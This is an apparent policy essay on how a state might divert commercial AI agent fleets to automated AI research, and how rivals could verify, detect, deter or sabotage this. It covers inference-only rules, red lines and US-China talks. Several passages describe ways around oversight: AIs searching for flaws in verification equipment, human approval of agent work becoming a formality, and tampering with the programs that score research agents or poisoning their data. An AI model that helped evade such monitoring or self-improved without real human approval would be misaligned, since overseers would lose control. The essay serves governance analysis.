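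A rival might learn more from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world, for inspectors to check later. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet generates roughly 4 terabytes of text a day. When customers use those chips, most of the answers leave the data center, while agents may keep much of their work inside. Inspectors could therefore ask further questions when little text leaves relative to the computation done, although the paper does not propose this test. The device would provide evidence about declared clusters, but inspectors would still need rules on which work to allow and another way to find undeclared chips.

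Hendrycks and Khoja also mention AI-assisted inspections. An AI inspector could read the agents' records inside a data center and send out only a short finding, which would protect customers' privacy and the developer's secrets. It would have to determine both what the work was and who assigned it, because ordinary customers also use coding agents for AI research. Both states would need to trust the inspector's weights and know that nobody had tampered with the records. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

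*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that some kinds of verification face both technical and political barriers, but that states can improve the prospects of an agreement now through research that lowers its costs and the security risks of admitting inspectors.

### A rule that allows only inference

A more ambitious plan would stop all training for a time. The nonprofit AI Futures Project released this plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would first declare their computing infrastructure, and the world would then pause new training runs, "probably via something like inference-only verification".

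Inspectors could check such a rule by sampling. The operator would keep protected records of the requests its models received and the answers they gave. Inspectors would choose some at random, rerun them on the weights the operator had declared and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. If 1 percent of the records were false, 500 checks would find at least one false record more than 99 percent of the time. Inspectors would also need compute accounting to show that the chips had done no other work. A matching answer would confirm which weights produced it, but not whether the model was serving a customer or developing better training methods for the government.

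An inference-only rule therefore treats different parts of the fleet's work very differently.

| Work by the fleet | Under the rule | Reading of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, better scaffolds, faster inference code | Allowed | Strict |
| Writing synthetic data | Allowed, but no model can train on it | Middle or loose |
| Testing training methods on small models | Blocked | Middle or loose |
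| Reinforcement learning and distillation | Blocked | Middle |
| A final large training run | Blocked | Loose |

However well inspectors enforce it, this rule can hold a state back only if the state must update the weights to reach a destabilizing capability. In that case, the rule can work even while a million agents keep running. The experiments with fixed models suggest that such updates are needed for general research ability, but leave more doubt about cyberweapons, where a program can check each attempt. A pause would test the strict reading, because inspectors could see whether fleets with unchanged weights kept getting better at research.

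The rule would need to define a weight update carefully. A strict ban would force companies such as Cursor, which keeps retraining its model on customer sessions, to change existing products. A rule that permitted small updates would let some post-training continue, and inspectors would have to measure how much.

A state could also save its agents' results until the pause ended. Synthetic data, faster code and untested training ideas would be ready when training became legal again or the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo worries about a similar problem with hardware, because a race that resumed after several years would have far more chips available. To limit secret research, Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models once training resumed. Kokotajlo wants conversations with customers to remain private, but if a government used a commercial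 service for research, its agents' work might look like either secret research or private customer conversations.

Plan A also depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centers open to each other's auditors. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. They also mention kits that would restrict existing data centers to inference.

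The missing 1.5 percent could still be a large fleet. In a country with five million H100 equivalents, it would be 75,000, more than the 48,000 in a tenth of OpenAI's fleet. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a covert project using the hidden chips to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But the plan also opposes releasing frontier weights publicly, because a covert project with sufficiently capable models could move very quickly. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends partly on keeping those models off the hidden chips.

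Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that if a state broke the agreement when it already had millions of expert-level AIs, an intelligence explosion could be over before inspectors noticed, even if detection took only several days. The state could also use those AIs to search for flaws in the verification equipment. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere have safeguards against helping with such a search, which inspectors would also have to check.

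Scher and colleagues propose a ban on dangerous research, which would address what an inference-only rule leaves out. Article IX of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how a government might enforce such a ban. Each country's own agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tell them which work the treaty forbids and penalize violations. This could work against a company or a university laboratory acting alone. But if the government itself ran the fleet of AI agents, the agency would have to report on its own government, and its list of researchers would not include the agents.

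## How much warning there would be, and where to draw a red line

A rival could not count on that agency for a warning and would have to find out about the fleet itself. Its time to respond would depend on how long the project took and how early somebody outside noticed. Nobody has published a schedule for this route, so any timeline must combine a few known durations with assumptions.

### Three timelines

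Suppose that each version of the route works and that the research takes a year.

| Stage | Strict reading | Middle reading | Loose reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the fleet | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | Assumed |
| Research | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Assumed |
| Small training runs | None | 1 month | 1 month | Assumed |
| Final large run | None | None | 22 days | Calculated from published figures |
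| Total | 13 months | 14 months | Nearly 15 months | |

Only the final run is based on published figures. It is a 90-day run, shortened to reflect one year of efficiency gains at the rate Amodei estimates for AI companies.

The month allowed for redirecting chips is a guess. OpenAI reassigned many of its research chips within a week in August 2026, but it didn't have to take them from customers. The month of small runs allows for 30 rounds of post-training, one a day. At 10²³ FLOP each, the 30 rounds together would use less computation than DeepSeek-R1's training.

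The one-year figure for the research has the least support, because nobody has measured how long a fleet of current agents would need. The 17-month estimate for reaching a tenfold pace cannot replace it, because that estimate counts from the point when AI does all the research.

The three versions take about equally long, but they give a rival different amounts of warning. Suppose the rival can detect only a large training run and needs two weeks to recognize one. If the state never starts one, the rival gets no warning. If the state finishes with a 22-day run, the rival gets about eight days, compared with 76 days without any gains in training efficiency. If agents had doubled the pace of those gains, the run would take less than six days and would end before the rival recognized it.

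A rival that can learn about the research itself is much more likely to get enough warning. If it has a 10 percent chance of learning about the research each month, its chance of finding out at least three months before the project succeeds is 65 percent under the strict reading, 69 percent under the middle one and 71 percent under the loose one. This assumes a government needs three months to check the report, consult its allies and act. Negotiators wanted a year in Iran's case, which here would require the rival to discover the fleet in its first month.

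The next table changes one assumption at a time in the strict timeline and gives the new chance of at least three months' warning.

| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the fleet takes 1 month | 1 week: 62% | 3 months: 72% |
| Research takes 12 months | 3 months: 10% | 36 months: 97% |
| Chance of detection is 10% a month | 1% a month: 10% | 30% a month: 97% |

The time it takes to redirect the chips hardly matters. The length of the research has by far the largest effect on when the capability arrives. The chance of detection affects warning as much as the length of the research does over these ranges, and ultimately more, because a rival with no way to learn about the fleet gets no warning however long the research takes. But nobody could get three months' warning if the research took only the days or weeks that Abecassis fears, instead of the months to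 years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

A rival that knew about the fleet would still have to work out what its agents could do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if automated development speeds up dangerous capabilities, governments may not recognize new threats from weapons and cyberattacks in time to intervene.

### A cyberweapon might come first

A narrow capability could arrive long before general AI research produces results. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A state with such a model could skip AI research and use its fleet of copies to search for flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid or military networks. If redirecting the chips took one month and the search took two, the project would take only three months.

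The danger depends on what the weapon could do. MIRI gives the example of a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, which would be a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states could probably harden their nuclear systems enough to still be able to strike back. A cyberweapon that only wrecked civilian infrastructure would still be alarming, and rivals would have less warning of it than of a missile defense, which requires factories and visible tests.

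States can reduce this danger by repairing their own systems, even if they get no warning. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* that American security agencies invest more in cyber defense. It also says that if AI research accelerated, jumps in cyber capability as large as the one it attributes to Anthropic's Claude Mythos might come every week or even every day. Defenders would then have to repair flaws about as fast as the fleet found them.

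### Candidate red lines

According to MIRI, a good red line is one that a state must cross to take the unwanted action, that rivals can monitor, and that governments can communicate clearly. Ordinary business also should not cross it, because rivals learn nothing from a line that every AI company crosses.

| Red line | Does it catch this route? | Do ordinary companies cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only the final run in the loose reading | Yes, with most frontier models |
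| Share of research automated | Yes, if anyone can measure it | Increasingly |
| Compute given to AI researchers | Yes, near the start | Possibly already |
| Measured capability | Only if rivals can test the state's best setup | Already, in cybersecurity |
| Self-improvement without human approval | Yes, but late, and only if people have really stepped back | No known case |

A training compute limit is the easiest red line to state as a number, but a fleet of existing models can do AI research for years without reaching it. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. A fleet would cross that line before anyone diverted it to AI research. But the data centers already exist, so enforcing the line now would mean shutting down commercial services that are operating normally.

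A limit on the automated share of AI research needs an agreed way to measure that share. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, reports that AI generates most new code at several frontier companies. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, but did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously. Depending on the definition, the automated share of AI research could be more than half, about a quarter, or zero. CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the trend.

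Companies are likely to cross a red line in the normal course of business, whatever measure it uses. The Institute for Progress cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If that forecast is roughly right, every leading company will eventually pass any threshold a government chooses.

A red line based on the compute given to AI researchers would track the danger of this route more closely, but it may not separate a state's fleet from a company's. On the cost-based estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's inference fleet could supply only about as much agent labor as OpenAI's own researchers were already using in October, so a limit low enough to apply to the state would also apply to the company. If the token-based estimates are right, the state would have at least 12 times that much labor, and a limit at ten times OpenAI's October use would separate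 the two for now.

OpenAI's agent use per researcher nearly doubled between mid-August and October, and at that pace the company would pass the limit around the middle of 2027. Governments would then have to keep raising the limit, and each increase would also allow a state to run a larger fleet of AI agents on research.

A capability limit addresses the danger directly. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, takes this approach. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI development. But MIRI notes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Under the strict reading, the state could also exceed the limit by changing a scaffold, with no new model to test.

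A ban on self-improvement without human approval would cause the fewest false alarms. According to Sarma and colleagues, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But human approval can be a formality. An official could approve the work of 10,000 agents by signing a summary each morning, without anyone having judged the work. A useful rule would have to specify who chooses the research questions and how much of the work people must be able to check and reject. It would also have to count changes to scaffolds and inference code as self-improvement, or it would not cover the strict reading at all.

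Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such difficulties that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They never said how destructive it would have to be, and apparently no rival wants to test the threshold. Courts likewise apply vague words such as "reasonable". But a company can cross a vague limit on research agents without realizing it, just by adding more of them as its business grows, whereas someone who attacks a power grid knows he is doing so.

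States could therefore attach different consequences to different lines. A large increase in the compute given to AI models doing research might justify questions and inspections, while a threat of sabotage would require evidence that people no longer directed the work. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that better transparency could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

### Sabotage against a working fleet

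A red line deters only if rivals can do something about a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. The first is spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, including stealing weights, degrading training runs and making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally attacks on many data centers or threats against things unrelated to AI.

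Covert sabotage is much less effective against inference than against training. Under the strict reading, there is no training run to degrade. Since copies of a model work independently, a failed chip stops only the copies running on it, and the state can load the same weights elsewhere. Corrupting the weights would achieve little once the state restored a clean copy. Stealing the weights would not slow the copies either. However, a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay in defense of MAIM counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

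The research agents may be a better target. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. A saboteur might also tamper with the program that scores the agents' results. Thousands of agents would then pursue bad ideas, and the state would have to recheck months of work after discovering the attack. Under the middle and loose readings, poisoned synthetic data could do similar damage to the next model.

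Open attacks are difficult because the same data centers serve customers and run the research. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency so that states can avoid attacking data centers that only run consumer services. If rivals promised to spare such data centers, a state would have a reason to hide its research there. Without such a promise, any attack would also cut off the hospitals, firms and foreign customers that use the service.

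Having customers also helps the state absorb damage. If research uses a tenth of the fleet, the state could lose almost nine tenths of its chips and continue the research at full strength by cutting off customers. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment program, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Losing that share of the chips would inconvenience customers without slowing the research.

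A missile strike would do more, but it could endanger a city, because inference data centers are often in or near one. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centers in remote areas to avoid this danger. Even a successful strike would not destroy the model, since the state could keep its weights and research results elsewhere.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work even against the training projects MAIM was designed for. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the project not worth pursuing even if it would succeed. MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress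 on both sides but didn't stop it. MIRI admits that these games are a limited sample. It concludes that denial is probably too weak to deter a state that hopes for world dominance, which leaves the far more dangerous threat of punishment.

Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centers or move the work elsewhere, which is easier for inference than for training. They also think the threat of sabotage might not be believable, because most governments regard training AI as normal and missile attacks on data centers as outrageous. Running a chatbot is surely even more normal than training one.

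The nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might hesitate to attack an American AI project. It would have more reason to hesitate if millions of people depended on the same data center.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Small attacks would show how seriously rivals take the project. The state would have to divert money and effort from research to protect itself, and if it kept hardening its data centers and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. The threat might also persuade it to develop AI in a less risky way.

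Delaying the project could give a rival valuable time in this case. If sabotage halved the speed of a 13-month project after its sixth month, the project would take 20 months, giving the rival seven more months to negotiate, repair its own software or catch up. But the rival could do this only if it knew about the fleet by then, and the threat of sabotage would do little to deter an owner who expects the project to stay hidden.

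### Proposals for pacing automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", doesn't set a limit on that pace. The Institute for Progress notes that the letter gives no specific evidence for its main claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

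The Institute for Progress, a think tank, nevertheless tries to turn the idea into a policy. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write guidelines defining an unacceptable level of risk from automated research and how much human oversight the research requires. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety research, defenses for society, or wider use of existing AI. The institute doesn't claim that current automation justifies such a step, and it leaves CAISI to set the numerical thresholds.

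One of the plan's remedies is to move compute from research to inference, but this would enlarge the fleet that a state could later divert to AI research. If OpenAI moved half of its 620,000 non-inference chips to serving customers, its inference fleet would grow from 480,000 chips to 790,000, and a tenth of it would grow from 48,000 to 79,000. The policy would therefore need some check on what the extra inference was used for.

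The Institute for Progress proposes contests in which teams try to break mock agreements without getting caught. One of its sample rules allows inference but no pretraining, and another forbids inference for research that makes viruses more dangerous. The think tank doesn't suggest a similar rule against inference for AI research, but such a rule would address this route directly. It would need an exemption for small amounts of inference, because otherwise it would affect every programmer who uses a coding assistant to improve AI software. The Institute for Progress warns that some harder rules, such as allowing reinforcement learning only when it aims to make models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

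Better reporting would help set any of these limits. Sarma and colleagues find that companies do not systematically report how much research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement came from an AI's ideas. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. These reports would inform the American government about its own companies, but they would not inform China. If the government had ordered the research, the company would be reporting to the project's sponsor.

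Chan and colleagues urge governments to say whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. If governments also did this, companies would at least know which activities might make them a target.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, though not yet this problem. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to meet again by November, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

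*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Comparing these tests would cover new models better than many copies of existing ones, because a state can switch existing copies to AI research without releasing anything.

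Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27 (the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

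A promise about military operations would not restrict a research fleet, even one designing weapons. The incident channel could be more useful, because a government that suspected a breakout could ask for an explanation before it attacked. A state running an ordinary commercial service could offer evidence of that, though a state attempting a breakout would have every reason to lie. Of the possible red lines, a ban on self-improvement without human approval fits best with what both leaders have already said about human control.

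Neither side has suggested giving up the race. Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, but he also wanted American AI companies to keep their technological lead. VOA reports that Trump still rejects "any form of globalist regulation". On November 16, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Those limits would reduce the number of AI copies China could run for AI research, but they also give it another reason to distrust American proposals. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The guidelines could specify how many copies may work on AI research in a country before its government has to answer questions about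 them.
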